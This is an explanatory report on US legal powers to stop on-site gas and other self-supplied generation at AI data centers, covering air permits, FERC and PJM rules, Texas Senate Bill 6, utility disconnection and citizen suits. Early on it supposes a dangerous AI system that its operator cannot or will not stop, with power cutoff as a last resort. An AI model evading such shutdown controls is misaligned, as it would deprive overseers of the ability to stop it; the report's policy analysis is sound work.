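# Legal authority to shut down privately generated power at data centers

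## Self-supplied power and what a shutdown order is

Self-supplied power is electricity that a data center, or a company working for it, generates at or near its site instead of buying it from the public grid. A data center is a building or campus of computers that store, process and transmit data. The newest ones train and run AI systems, and the largest would each use as much electricity as a big city. Data centers have generally bought their power from the local electric utility, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and the Electricity Grid* (2026). Many developers no longer want to wait for a grid connection, which can take up to seven years in northern Virginia, according to Thomas's *Bypassing the Grid*, a June 2026 report from the research firm Cleanview. They build a power plant beside the computers instead, nearly always one that runs on natural gas.

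A shutdown order is any binding order from an agency, official or court that requires a generator to stop. When a data center buys its power from the grid, the utility can also disconnect it. An on-site plant weakens or removes that control, leaving a scattered set of legal powers over air pollution, energy emergencies, gas pipelines, reactors and land. Some people are interested in these powers because they think cutting the electricity may be the last resort against a dangerous AI system that its operator cannot or will not stop. Others worry that officials could use the same powers to close private plants arbitrarily.

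### Gas, diesel and reactors

Most self-supplied data centers burn pipeline gas on site, in turbines or reciprocating engines. Hot exhaust spins a turbine's blades, while burning gas drives a reciprocating engine's pistons, as in a truck. Both machines turn a generator, and cables carry the current a short distance to the computers. Utilities usually buy very large turbines for steady power, but some buyers must now wait until the early 2030s for them. Thomas found only one data center project that plans to use these large turbines on site. The other projects link many smaller machines. GE Vernova sells a 35-megawatt turbine on a trailer that it says it can install in 14 days. At Stargate Frontier, a Texas campus for Oracle and OpenAI, the supplier VoltaGrid plans 620 engines of roughly four megawatts each, or 2,580 megawatts in total.

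The Clean Air Act distinguishes a "stationary source" of pollution, which is fixed in place, from a "mobile source", which is a vehicle or portable engine. A mobile source mostly has to meet manufacturing standards and needs no site permit. When Elon Musk's company xAI brought trailer-mounted turbines to its sites around Memphis, a dispute arose over which kind of source they were.

Fuel cells, which turn gas into electricity by a chemical reaction, are the main alternative to burning it. Oracle plans up to 2.45 gigawatts of them at Project Jupiter in New Mexico. They emit far less nitrogen oxide than turbines but depend on the pipeline just as much. Many sites add batteries, because the load of an AI training run can jump or drop faster than an engine can follow. At Bowling Green, Ohio, the energy company Williams is pairing a 350-megawatt plant for Meta with batteries that hold 678 megawatt-hours.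 If the gas stopped, full batteries could also carry a 350-megawatt load for just under two hours.

Conventional data centers keep diesel generators for outages, and a large campus may have many of them. They draw on tanks at the site, so closing a gas valve does not stop them. Reactors built for a single data center are still only planned. Fermi America, a developer near Amarillo, Texas, has announced four large Westinghouse reactors totaling 4.5 gigawatts, but Thomas judged them years away from permitting. The company's first two gigawatts run entirely on gas.

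Thomas (2026), in *Data Center Developers Have Announced More Than 100 GW*, counted more than 100 gigawatts of announced self-supplied power for US data centers in October 2026, across more than 100 gas plants. His June count was about 90 gigawatts at 59 data centers. An older Cleanview figure of about 48 gigawatts still appears in some sources, such as Liu (2026), *On site and behind-the-meter power generation for AI data centers*, a law student's guide to the subject, but it is out of date because developers have announced so much more since then.

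Very little of the 100 gigawatts is running. In June about 2 gigawatts was, three quarters of it at xAI's Colossus sites. Another 1.1 gigawatts was under construction, about 32 had permits, and 53 existed only as announcements or early plans. By October, Thomas reported, operating capacity had nearly doubled and capacity under construction had roughly quadrupled, which implies a little under 4 gigawatts running and a little over 4 being built. Much of the rest may never be built. Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026), which covers large data center proposals regardless of power source, forecasts that only a quarter of the planned capacity will end up in use. Officials can therefore still stop most of the planned plants by withholding a permission, while only a handful of sites so far have had running generators that they could order shut down.

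### Islanded, behind the meter, or backup only

"Behind the meter" means on the customer's side of the utility meter. The industry uses the phrase for almost any on-site plant, even one at a site with no utility connection, and Cleanview's totals use the same loose definition. The legal treatment depends heavily on whether a wire connects the site to the grid and what that wire carries.

An islanded site has no electrical connection to the public grid. Amazon plans one at GW Ranch in Pecos County, Texas. Thomas (2026) reports in *Amazon Is Behind One of the Largest Planned Gas Power Plants* that 35 turbines there would supply up to 7.65 gigawatts. The developers of the Monarch campus in West Virginia and the Joule campus in Utah also plan to run them without a utility connection.

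Other sites have both behind-the-meter generation and a full or partial grid connection. At Stargate Abilene in Texas, the developer Crusoe finished ten turbines totaling 360 megawatts in January 2026 so that OpenAI could begin large training runs before the full grid connection was ready. The turbines can become backup once the grid supply proves reliable. At such sites, an order against the on-site plant and a disconnection by the utility each remove part of the supply, so stopping the computers may require both.

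Traditionally, a data center draws power from the grid and has backup generators that run for tests and during outages. An order to shut down those generators does not affect the computers while the grid is supplying power. Disconnecting the data center from the grid causes the generators to start.

Sites move between these arrangements. Amazon says it designed GW Ranch to switch to grid service when a connection becomes available. Meta's plant in El Paso is to operate off-grid for five years, after which the local utility will probably seek to connect it. Such moves may take longer than the developers suggest. BloombergNEF's *Powering the Data Center Boom* (2026) warns that many on-site gas plants meant as a stopgap could keep running for years, because once a company has paid for the plant, it is often cheaper to keep using it.

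The federal government has attached one legal consequence to islanding so far. In a memorandum of July 16, 2026, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) took the position that the Acid Rain Program, a part of the Clean Air Act that caps sulfur dioxide from power plants, does not apply to plants "not connected in any way to the larger electricity grid". According to an agency press release (EPA, 2026), the program covers facilities that sell electricity or must report to the Energy Department as generating units, and islanded plants do neither. A plant that later connects to the grid may become subject to the program.

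The environmental law group Earthjustice replied that the statute contains no such exemption. The memorandum is also legally weak. The EPA issued it without a formal rulemaking and disclaimed any final decision about a particular plant, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Environmental Justice Tracker*. Even if the EPA's reading survives, it removes plants that leave the grid from only one air program. The law firm WilmerHale's *Islanded, But Not Unregulated or Unchallenged* (2026) notes that an islanded plant still needs the preconstruction permit required for large new sources of pollution, and must still meet the performance standards for new equipment and the limits on hazardous pollutants.

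### Who regulates what

The EPA writes the national air rules, but state and local agencies issue most air permits for data centers, according to the EPA's *Clean Air Act Resources for Data Centers*. Their permit programs must meet a federal minimum. A large plant needs a preconstruction permit first and then a renewable operating permit, called a Title V permit after the part of the Clean Air Act that requires it.

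In spring and summer 2026, the Energy Department used its emergency power under section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act to keep generators running. During extreme heat, it directed grid operators and other energy providers to maximize output from certain units, and in some cases to have data centers run their backup generators as a last resort before the most severe level of grid emergency. The EPA treated those hours as emergency operation, so they did not count toward the 50 hours that certain backup engines may run in non-emergency situations. It is less clear whether section 202(c) also lets the department order a plant to stop.

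The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates interstate transmission and wholesale sales of electricity, while the states regulate retail sales, local distribution, and the location and type of power plants, according to the law firm Pillsbury. An islanded plant that makes no wholesale sales does neither of the things FERC regulates, and Liu concludes that the commission has no jurisdiction over it. The DATA Act, a bill Senator Tom Cotton introduced in January 2026, would exempt fully off-grid suppliers from the Federal Power Act, according to ArentFox Schiff's *The Future of Data Center Power*. That exemption would presumably also remove the Energy Department's emergency authority over those suppliers under section 202(c) of the act.

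Developers sometimes overlook the authority that state utility regulators have over privately generated power. In most states the local utility has an exclusive right to sell electricity at retail, so a separate company that builds a gas plant next door and sells the output to the data center may be breaking state law unless an exception applies. Generating power for one's own use raises fewer legal problems. A reactor needs a license from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) even if it never feeds the grid. Individual data centers typically fall under state and local siting authority, as the Congressional Research Service's *Data Center Energy Infrastructure* notes, though a gas pipeline or a particular type of generation can bring in a federal agency.

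### Four ways to stop a plant

An official can refuse or delay a permit before a plant runs, or revoke one later, which takes away the plant's right to run. In Vineland, New Jersey, the computing company Nebius has struggled to get an air permit for a 400-megawatt gas plant, and seven of the nine blocks of computing capacity it owes Microsoft under a $17.4 billion contract depend on that plant. Neither refusing nor revoking a permit is a shutdown order in the strict sense. An owner who keeps the turbines going without a permit is breaking the law, but someone still has to make the owner stop.

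An agency can directly order the owner to shut down the generators if it finds that the conditions in its statute are met. Some statutes make the order binding immediately, before any hearing, while others require a hearing first.

A judge issues an injunction. A government can request one, and under the Clean Air Act and some other statutes, private parties can too, by bringing a citizen suit, in which they enforce the statute themselves against an alleged violator. The judge can weigh the harm of closing the plant against the harm of letting it run. Disobeying the injunction is contempt of court.

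The remaining way to shut down a plant is to act through a third party, usually the fuel supplier. The plant keeps its permits and its owner receives no order, but the turbines stop because there is no gas. New Mexico came close to this in 2026 when it blocked a planned pipeline that was to supply the 2.45-gigawatt plant at Project Jupiter, but the state was refusing to allow new construction. Ordering a gas company to cut off an operating customer, which the industry calls curtailment, is a different act under different law.

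### Five questions about any such power

How a legal power can be used against a running plant depends on who may use it, what they must show, how quickly it takes effect, how long it lasts, whom it is directed at, and what can stop it. Little of this is clear from the power's name. A dispute in San Antonio shows how much each of these points matters.

On July 22, 2026, the Environmental Integrity Project, the Sierra Club and Public Citizen gave notice that they intended to sue over two data center campuses with two on-site gas plants and 151 backup diesel generators. Private organizations may therefore use this legal power without any official's consent. The three groups would have to show that the developers avoided the preconstruction permit for major sources by splitting one large source of pollution into several small ones, each with a lighter permit. Whether the developers did so depends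 partly on engineering and partly on ownership and purpose. Earthjustice has made a related argument about the plant that the EPA used as its example of islanding. It argues that the plant counts as a "support facility" under the EPA's own test because it stands beside the data center and exists only to serve it.

A lawsuit by the groups would be slow to shut down the turbines. The Clean Air Act requires them to wait 60 days after giving notice, so the earliest they could file a complaint was late September. Even then, the turbines could keep running until a judge ordered otherwise. An order would probably last until the developers obtained the missing permit, so the length of the closure would depend on the state agency.

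The company that runs the computers often does not own the plant that powers them, so it may not be obvious whom a shutdown order addresses. Williams, for example, builds the Ohio plants that power Meta's data centers. An order that binds only the plant's owner leaves the data center's operator free to bring in other generators, if it can get them and the necessary permits.

Citizen suits also face an unusual number of obstacles. If the EPA brings its own enforcement case and pursues it diligently, private groups cannot bring theirs, even if the agency seeks much less than a shutdown. The federal government can also intervene against the plaintiffs. WilmerHale notes that the government recently moved to do so in another citizen suit and asked the court to dismiss the case as a threat to national and energy security.

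## Controls that depend on a grid connection

### How a utility cuts off a large customer

A utility can disconnect a data center from the public grid within minutes and without a court order. Its right to do so comes from its tariff, a regulator-approved schedule of rates and conditions, and very large customers usually sign a contract as well. The wording varies by state, but the permitted grounds are similar. The utility may disconnect immediately if a customer's equipment is dangerous or disturbs other customers' supply. If the customer has not paid its bills or has broken the terms of service, the utility generally has to give notice and time to fix the problem.

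In a power shortage, the order to cut power comes from the grid operator, which balances supply and demand across a region. PJM Interconnection does this in all or part of 13 eastern and midwestern states and the District of Columbia, and ERCOT does it in most of Texas. As reserves run low, the operator declares successive levels of emergency and calls on customers who have agreed to cut their use. If that is not enough, it tells each utility how many megawatts of demand to disconnect, which is called load shedding. The utility chooses which circuits to cut, and its control room signals a substation to open a circuit breaker. A large data center often has its own substation, so the utility can disconnect it without cutting power to its neighbors. If the grid's frequency falls too fast for people to react, relays open some breakers automatically.

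None of this is a general power to close a business. A utility must serve customers who pay and follow the rules, and a regulator or court can order it to reconnect one that it cut off for another reason. Load shedding has to end when the shortage does. A utility that disconnected a data center because it feared what the computers were doing would have no obvious clause to rely on, unless the danger was electrical. Many tariffs protect a utility that acts on a public authority's order, but the authority needs separate legal authority to give the order.

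A city could try to reserve a broader right in advance. In *Retain the Right to Curb or Shut Down Energy During Citywide Emergencies*, the AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the social effects of AI, recommends a binding clause in the energy approval process that would let the city curb or temporarily shut down a data center's energy supply. The institute warns that cities may need the cooperation of utilities or state regulators. The proposal is meant to protect residents' electricity, for instance during a heat wave, so a clause written in those terms would not cover an emergency that left the grid unharmed.

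### Texas Senate Bill 6

Texas has gone furthest in ensuring that a utility can disconnect a data center. Senate Bill 6 took effect when the governor signed it on June 20, 2025, according to COMPASS (2025), a University of Texas guide to the law. It covers non-critical customers that take power at transmission voltage and connect after December 31, 2025. All of them are subject to curtailment whenever ERCOT orders mandatory load shedding, according to the law firm Butler Snow. The utility must have the necessary procedures and equipment in place before it connects the customer, according to the law firm Foley's *Senate Bill 6 Positions Texas to Better Manage Large Electrical Loads*. In practice, that generally means a breaker that the utility can open remotely.

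The bill's best-known threshold, 75 megawatts, matters mainly for its other provisions. A customer of at least that size counts as a "large load" when it seeks to share a connection with an existing power plant, and it can join a voluntary program for reducing demand. ERCOT must give participants at least 24 hours' notice, and they must then stay curtailed for the whole energy emergency. Utility Dive reports that they can comply by using less power or by switching to backup generation. A data center that switches to backup generation stops drawing power from the grid for a few hours, but its computers may keep running as before.

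The Public Utility Commission of Texas has written the rules in stages. One rule, *16 TAC §25.205*, covers large loads that share a connection with an existing generator. The general standards for connecting large loads were still a proposal in March 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Texas Senate Bill 6 Update* (2026).

According to *PUCT affirms curtailment authority over co-located data centers*, by the law firm White & Case, a data center with a shared grid connection must be able to cut its consumption completely within 30 minutes of an emergency instruction from ERCOT, and it gets no compensation. It also cannot join programs that pay customers to reduce demand.

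On July 24, 2026, the commission applied these conditions to a 260-megawatt AI data center planned with Google in Armstrong County. The data center would share the grid connection of a 265.5-megawatt wind farm with another data center of about the same size. The developers argued that they should only have to offset the wind power they were taking away from the grid. ERCOT replied that companies could then pair huge computing loads with token generators and leave most of the load beyond its control. The commission agreed. Together, the two data centers must be able to drop 525.5 megawatts, about twice what the wind farm can produce. If only one shut down, the other could absorb the wind power before it reached the grid.

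The developers also objected that a 30-minute shutdown could damage servers and destroy data. The commission treated this as a commercial risk the developers had accepted in exchange for a faster connection. It did, however, require ERCOT to give 60 minutes' notice "when practicable". The conditions bind any later owner, and the commission must review them after three to five years.

ERCOT can use this power to stop an AI data center at short notice, but only in a grid emergency. The commission justified it as a way to free the wind farm's output for other customers. The order covers only the load behind the wind farm's connection, and the wider site also has 933 megawatts of off-grid gas turbines under construction. White & Case suggests that the shutdown duty could encourage developers to install long-duration batteries or build fully islanded sites.

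Texas can also delay a connection. On August 3, 2026, Governor Greg Abbott directed an audit of every data center in ERCOT's queue for large loads, and ERCOT postponed the next phase of its connection studies until the audit was complete. A developer can avoid the queue by not requesting a connection.

### PJM's rules and FERC's large-load orders

Most of the Texas grid is outside FERC's jurisdiction because it is largely separate from the grids of other states. PJM needs FERC's approval for its rules. On December 18, 2025, FERC found those rules unjust and unreasonable, partly because they set no clear terms for "co-located load", meaning a customer that connects directly to a power plant on the plant's side of its link to PJM. The owners of PJM's transmission lines handled such projects in different ways, according to Troutman Energy Report (2026). On June 18, 2026, FERC upheld most of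 its decision.

Under the new framework, a co-located data center that can limit how much it draws from the grid no longer needs full transmission service. A utility or other supplier can instead buy firm service for it up to a contracted amount, or cheaper non-firm service that PJM interrupts before firm service. Sites waiting for grid upgrades can use an interim service. National Law Review's *FERC Takes Further Action on Co-Located Load, Behind-the-Meter Generation* (2026) reports that a customer may choose 0 megawatts of non-firm service. Such a site stays electrically connected but has no right to draw energy.

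FERC doubted that penalties alone would keep these sites within their limits, so it required control equipment that holds each site's draw to the contracted amount. PJM and the transmission owner must approve the design. PJM wanted to end a customer's service after one failure to obey a curtailment instruction or one equipment malfunction. FERC rejected this as too harsh and told PJM to end service after a second failure. A first malfunction can still lead to a suspension of up to 120 days. Even a customer that loses the new services can apply for full transmission service once the necessary upgrades are complete.

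Controls that depend on a grid connection limit what a site takes from the grid, but not what it generates and uses itself. If the owner of an existing power plant does not want a transmission customer for its data center, it can disconnect the plant from PJM and supply the data center as an island.

FERC also limited how much on-site generation PJM customers can subtract from their demand when PJM calculates their transmission charges. The amount was previously unlimited. It is now capped at 50 megawatts at any one location, excluding backup power, although arrangements with a contract in place by December 18, 2025 can keep the old terms until the contract expires. The cap makes it more expensive to combine a large behind-the-meter plant with a grid connection, but it doesn't give anyone a new way to turn the plant off.

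The new services are not yet available. PJM proposed to start them on June 1, 2029, and FERC urged it to consider an earlier date.

FERC has been less willing to let PJM ration power to data centers that buy from the grid in the ordinary way. In March 2026, it denied a complaint from PJM's independent market monitor. The monitor had asked FERC to rule that PJM may add large data centers only when it can serve them reliably, according to a summary from the New York State Reliability Council (NYSRC, 2026). FERC found that the monitor had not met its burden of proof. FERC was also already considering the same issues in other cases, RTO Insider reported.

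PJM then proposed its own plan to curtail large loads that did not bring matching new generation. FERC rejected most of it on October 9, 2026. The plan intruded on state jurisdiction and might be discriminatory, according to Howland's *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan* (2026). FERC did accept a definition of "large load" and a registry of such loads (Troutman Energy Report, *FERC Practice*). The decision left it largely to the states to decide whether to cut data centers' power during shortfalls, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' news summary *FERC Nixes PJM Grid's Plan To Cut Power To Data Centers* (2026). The decision did not affect the older practice of load shedding, in which PJM tells utilities how much load to drop and the utilities choose which customers to cut.

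FERC has not adopted a national rule either. In October 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright asked it to standardize how large loads connect to the transmission system. FERC responded in June 2026 with separate orders telling the six regional grid operators under its jurisdiction to defend their existing rules or propose changes. White & Case reports that FERC left the rulemaking docket open for possible action in the rest of the country. The order to PJM, *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026), suggests defining a large load as a new customer of at least 50 megawatts connected at more than 69 kilovolts.

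Major grid operators filed their proposals on November 16, 2026. PJM wants to study new loads and new power plants together in a single one-year review, while others focused on flexible demand, cost transparency and rules for customers that bring their own capacity (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). All of these proposals concern customers that want a grid connection.

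### What islanding removes

An islanded site has no utility breaker to open. Every switch between the turbines and the computers belongs to the data center company, its power supplier or another private business. A supplier may have a contractual right to stop deliveries, most obviously for non-payment, but it has no public duty to use that right and may depend on the data center for all its revenue.

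Load shedding, in which a grid operator drops customers to bring demand on the shared system back into line with supply, also serves no purpose at an islanded data center. The data center adds nothing to that demand, and shutting it down would not free electricity for anyone else because its plant has no line to send power out.

New federal reliability rules will probably not cover these sites either. On October 21, 2026, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which writes mandatory standards for the grid, asked FERC to approve two new registration categories, for owners and for operators of "computational loads". Registration would let the corporation apply standards directly to data centers as well as to the utilities that serve them. But Congress limited this authority to users, owners and operators of the interconnected bulk power system, and an islanded data center is none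 of these.

Section 201(b) of the Federal Power Act is the main limit on FERC's own authority. Except where the act specifically provides otherwise, the section excludes facilities that generate electricity, local distribution lines, lines used only for transmission within one state, and "facilities for the transmission of electric energy consumed wholly by the transmitter". If one company owns the turbines, cables and computers and uses all the power itself, its cables fit the last exclusion almost exactly.

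Many data centers, however, do not own their power plants. When Williams generates power for Meta, one company transmits the electricity and another consumes it, so the exclusion for a transmitter's own power does not clearly apply. If such a plant is islanded, any exemption from FERC regulation would have to come from the rest of section 201. A sale directly to the data center is a retail sale, which FERC does not regulate. A sale to a middleman that resold the power to the data center would be wholesale, but FERC could regulate it only if it were in interstate commerce.

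When a data center generates and uses its power within one state, federal jurisdiction depends on whether it is connected to the grid. In *Federal Power Commission v. Florida Power & Light* (1972), the Supreme Court upheld federal jurisdiction over a utility that had no direct connection to another state, because its power mixed with power that crossed the state line. Without a grid connection, the data center's power doesn't mix with power from other states. A private line that crossed a state border would be a different matter, even if it never connected to the public grid.

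These exclusions leave open whether the Energy Secretary could give an islanded plant an emergency order under section 202(c). They also do not stop a state from acting. Foley's *FERC Opens New Paths for Co-Located Loads in PJM* points out that FERC's December 2025 order affirmed states' "exclusive authority" over the terms of retail sales and where generators may be built.

### State exemptions for off-grid suppliers

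Some states have started to give up part of that authority. New Hampshire's House Bill 672, enacted in 2025, exempts off-grid electricity providers from regulation as public utilities, including those that serve small customers. Utah's Senate Bill 132, from the same year, is aimed at projects the size of data centers. It allows a private supplier to serve a customer whose new demand will reach at least 100 megawatts within five years, over a closed system separate from the utility's network.

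Both laws remove one possible way to force a shutdown. Where the local utility has an exclusive right to sell electricity, a regulator or the utility could seek an order against an outside company that sells power to a data center without permission. If the company had no other customer, an order to stop selling would in effect require it to stop generating. An exempt supplier sells lawfully, so it could not be ordered to stop on this ground.

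The exemptions last only while the supplier stays off the grid. A developer that later connects its plant, as Amazon expects to be able to do at GW Ranch in Texas, may become subject to the regulation it avoided by staying off the grid. An exempt plant may still need a state siting certificate.

### The EPA's clarification on acid rain

The EPA's July 16, 2026 memorandum treats islanded plants as outside the Acid Rain Program. Its effect is much smaller than that of these exemptions, although it is sometimes mentioned alongside them. The EPA's example is a planned plant of about 500 megawatts that would supply a neighboring data center with a different owner.

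The EPA's argument depends on the 1990 edition of the Energy Department's Form 860. The program's rules define a generator partly by whether its owner would have had to report it on that form. The form defines an electric utility as an organization that supplies power "primarily for use by the public", which an islanded plant does not do.

Earthjustice's *Acid Rain Program and “Islanded” Power Generation Facilities* (2026), a letter written with the Natural Resources Defense Council, replies that the form's definition applies only to the form. The program itself defines a utility as any person that sells electricity. This is a strong objection to the EPA's example, since a plant that powers another company's data center presumably sells electricity to that company.

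Leaving the program could make it harder to prove that a plant had violated other parts of the Clean Air Act. Plants in the program must monitor their emissions continuously and report the results to the EPA, which publishes them. An islanded plant outside the program would have to monitor only what its permits and other air rules require, and outsiders might find it harder to learn how much it ran.

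### When the site has both turbines and a grid connection

Suppose a data center uses 300 megawatts, has turbines that can produce 360, and also has a utility connection. If the utility opens its breaker, the site can no longer import or export power, and its turbines must immediately match the load on their own. The computers continue to run if the site's controls and batteries keep the frequency steady. In that case, disconnection has little effect except to remove the site's backup supply, so a turbine failure that the grid would have covered could force the operator to shut down some of the computers.

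The result would be different if the turbines depended on the grid to stay stable, which may be true even at a data center that draws no energy from it. Morgan Lewis (2025), a law firm, notes that co-located loads are synchronized with the transmission system and benefit from some of the services that keep it steady. If the plant was not designed to run alone, opening the breaker could trip the turbines and leave the computers on batteries and diesel. An official would need to know how the site was built before relying on disconnection to stop the turbines. Developers have good reason to build plants that can run alone, because they want to keep computing during blackouts.

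If turbines can carry only part of a data center's load, the operator chooses which computers to keep running after a disconnection. A data center that used 600 megawatts and had the same 360 megawatts of turbines would have to shed at least 240 megawatts. The operator could protect its most important work, so the utility could reduce the amount of computing but not decide which programs stopped.

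Officials could also order the turbines at such a site to stop. Ordinarily the data center would then draw power from the grid, but PJM's new rules could prevent this, because the required control equipment would hold the site to its contracted draw. A data center that had reserved 0 megawatts would get no grid power, and its computers would stop once its batteries and any backup generators ran out. An order to stop the turbines could therefore be enough to shut down a site like this, where opening the utility's breaker would have little effect. Texas is considering connections with a firm cap on grid use, which might have a similar effect to PJM's rules.

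## Refusing, reopening and revoking air permits

A gas plant needs an air permit whether or not it is connected to the grid. State and local agencies can withhold the permit before construction, refuse to renew it, or revoke it while the plant is running. Withholding it is by far the easiest, because delay holds up a plant that hasn't been built but gives an existing one more time to run.

### The two permits

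A large new plant needs a preconstruction permit under New Source Review, a program Congress created in 1977. Where the air meets national standards, a plant needs a "prevention of significant deterioration" (PSD) permit if it could emit at least 250 tons a year of a regulated pollutant, or 100 tons if it belongs to a listed industry, according to EPA's *Begin Actual Construction in the New Source Review (NSR) Preconstruction Permitting Program* (2026). The list includes large steam-electric plants, so turbines whose exhaust heat drives a second, steam-powered turbine usually face the 100-ton threshold. Simple turbines and reciprocating engines usually face the 250-ton threshold. Where the air fails the standards, the threshold is 100 tons or less, depending on the pollutant and how polluted the air is.

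The applicant has to model how the pollution will spread and commit to strict emission controls, and the public can comment. This process often takes a year or more, according to Jenner & Block's *EPA Proposes New Definition of “Begin Actual Construction” for NSR Permitting* (2026).

The Title V permit, which comes later, collects a plant's air-pollution duties in one document and lasts at most five years. Federal rules generally let a new plant run under its preconstruction permit for up to 12 months before its owner applies for a Title V permit, and then give the state 18 months to decide. If the owner and the state both use all their time, the plant runs for two and a half years before it has a Title V permit to revoke. Some states shorten this gap by processing the two permits together.

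Both requirements depend on how much a plant can emit, whether or not it is connected to the grid. The EPA's July 2026 memorandum on the Acid Rain Program may still affect Title V, because a plant in that program needs a Title V permit however little it emits. Some smaller islanded plants may therefore now avoid Title V as well. Neither permit applies to a turbine that counts as a mobile source, and the dispute over xAI's turbines in Southaven, Mississippi, is about whether they do.

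Some developers keep their plants' emissions just under the major-source thresholds. Harder reports in *Trump moves to ease environmental rules for data centers* (2026) that one of VoltaGrid's permits in San Antonio limits nitrogen oxides to 49.97 tons a year, where the threshold is 50. A plant that stays under the threshold needs only a minor-source permit from the state. It usually has no Title V permit, so state law alone determines how an official could revoke the state permit.

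To prove that the San Antonio developers split up one source, the groups threatening to sue must meet an EPA test. Equipment counts as a single source only if it is on adjacent land, belongs to the same industrial grouping and is under common control. The agency narrowed this test in 2018 and 2019, according to Harvard EELP's tracker *New Source Review*. Common control now means that one company can dictate decisions of the other that affect its duties under air rules. A data center that buys power from an independent company next door might therefore count as a separate source from the plant that powers it, even though neither would exist there without the other.

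### Refusing permission before construction

Refusing a preconstruction permit blocks a plant before it is built, so the agency does not need to order a shutdown. The applicant must show that the plant will meet the rules and cannot install the turbines until the agency agrees. The Clean Air Act gives the agency one year to decide on a complete PSD application, but the agency can ask for more information before it accepts the application as complete. The owner can appeal a refusal but cannot build the plant while the appeal is pending.

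The EPA wants to let developers build more before they get an air permit. Its rules forbid them to "begin actual construction" of a major source without one. In the 1970s and 1980s, the agency interpreted that phrase to cover any permanent work on the site aimed at completing the source, according to Sidley's *EPA Proposal Could Reduce New Source Review-Related Delays for Major Construction Projects*. In September 2025 it took a narrower view, agreeing that a semiconductor company in Arizona could put up the "core and shell" of a building before getting a permit for the polluting equipment inside.

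On May 13, 2026, the EPA proposed to write that view into its rules. The proposal would let developers lay utility lines, pour concrete pads and put up many kinds of buildings before they had a permit. They still could not install turbines or build structures specifically configured to support them until they had one.

The EPA had not published a final version of the proposed rule by early December 2026. The comment period closed on June 29, and the agency had aimed to finish the rule in September, according to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke. Environmental groups argue that the statute requires a permit before work starts on the facility, not just on the parts that emit pollution. Their argument has some support in the text, which bars construction of a "major emitting facility" without a permit.

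A final rule would not change agencies' authority to refuse a permit, but it could make that authority harder to use. Computer halls emit nothing themselves, so a developer could finish much of a campus before the agency decided on the turbines. The EPA says early work will not influence permit decisions and developers do it at their own economic risk, according to Gibson Dunn's *EPA Continues Push to Streamline Clean Air Act Major Source Permitting Process* (2026). Even so, a state agency would find it awkward to refuse the turbine permit when the campus was nearly complete and customers were waiting.

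### Refusing to renew a Title V permit

The obvious time to withdraw permission from a running plant is when its Title V permit comes up for renewal. A renewal goes through the same steps as a first permit, including at least 30 days for public comment and an opportunity for a hearing. The agency may renew only if the new permit's conditions provide for compliance with every applicable air requirement, and state law can add grounds for refusal. The EPA has 45 days to object, and the state cannot issue the permit over its objection. If the EPA does not object, members of the public then have 60 days to petition it to do so.

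A permit's expiry rarely shuts down a plant by itself. Under the federal rule, published in eCFR's *Permit issuance, renewal, reopenings, and revisions*, an expired permit ends the right to operate unless the owner filed a timely and complete renewal application, which generally means filing at least six months before the permit expires. An owner who did so can keep running the plant until the agency takes final action, even if the agency misses its 18-month deadline.

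An owner loses the protection by missing a written deadline to submit information the agency needs to process the application. The EPA can also terminate a permit, or revoke and reissue it, when a state fails to act on a renewal in time.

Under section 558(c) of the federal Administrative Procedure Act, if the holder of a license for a continuing activity files a timely and sufficient renewal application, the license does not expire until the agency makes a final decision on it. Otherwise, a slow agency could close a business that had met every legal requirement. The section binds only federal agencies, including the EPA in the few places where it issues air permits itself, but many states have similar laws.

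New York's version, section 401 of the State Administrative Procedure Act, protects permit holders for longer. After the agency refuses a renewal, the old permit continues until the last day for seeking court review, or until a later date that the court sets, so the owner can still have a valid permit while it prepares a lawsuit.

### Reopening or terminating a permit early

An agency can reopen a permit before it expires. Federal rules require it to do so if the permit contains a material mistake or rests on inaccurate statements, or if the agency must revise or revoke the permit to ensure compliance. New pollution requirements can also trigger a reopening, in most cases only if a major source has at least three years left on its permit.

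The agency must give the owner at least 30 days' notice before it reopens the permit, although it can shorten this notice in an emergency. In either case, it must then follow the same procedure as for a new permit, including public comment and the opportunity for a hearing.

Most reopenings have no fixed deadline. The federal rule requires states to design their programs to finish most significant permit changes within nine months, and it allows 18 months for a new permit. A contested reopening would probably take about as long. The old permit remains in force until the agency finishes.

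A reopening is also limited to the parts of the permit for which there is cause. If a data center's turbines exceeded their nitrogen oxide limit while its backup diesel generators complied with theirs, the agency could reopen the terms for the turbines but could not use the same proceeding to withdraw permission for the diesel generators.

Section 502 of the Clean Air Act also requires each state program to include the power to terminate a permit for cause, or to revoke it and issue a new one with different terms. 40 CFR 70.6, the federal rule on permit contents, requires every Title V permit to state that violating it is a ground for termination. An agency therefore does not have to prove that the plant endangers anyone. Under the rule's wording, a missed monitoring report would be enough, though a court might well find termination disproportionate to such a small violation.

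The owner can normally insist on a hearing before losing the permit. New York allows an agency to suspend a license at once if it finds that public health, safety or welfare "imperatively requires emergency action", but the agency must then promptly start proceedings on whether to revoke it. Where the federal Administrative Procedure Act applies, the agency must first give the license holder written notice of what it did wrong and a chance to comply, unless the violation was willful or public health, interest or safety requires faster action.

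Officials and courts often have reasons to prefer a fine and a deadline to a closure. In June 2022, the federal government sued over EES Coke, a plant near Detroit that makes coke, a fuel for steel production. A federal court found in August 2025 that the plant had violated the Clean Air Act by increasing its sulfur dioxide pollution. In February 2026, the court ordered the plant's parent company, DTE Energy, to apply for the missing preconstruction permits within 250 days, and ordered DTE and three subsidiaries to pay $100 million. It allowed this time even though it had found that the plant's emissions contributed to early deaths. DTE appealed and asked for a stay. The case was an enforcement lawsuit, not a permit revocation, but an agency deciding whether to terminate a data center's permit would have the same milder options.

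An agency has less opportunity to withdraw a preconstruction permit, which usually doesn't expire once the plant is built and so never needs renewal. A federal PSD permit does lapse if the developer fails to start construction within 18 months. The preconstruction permit's emission limits later carry over into the Title V permit, and an agency that wants to withdraw permission will usually act against the Title V permit.

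If an agency did close a plant this way, the owner could now restart it more easily than in the past. The EPA used to presume that a plant idle for two years or more had shut down permanently and needed a new preconstruction permit to reopen. It abandoned that policy in September 2025, after a federal appeals court held that the agency had exceeded its authority by applying it to an idled refinery that had not been modified. A data center's plant that lost and later regained its Title V permit would not need to repeat New Source Review unless the owner had made a major modification.

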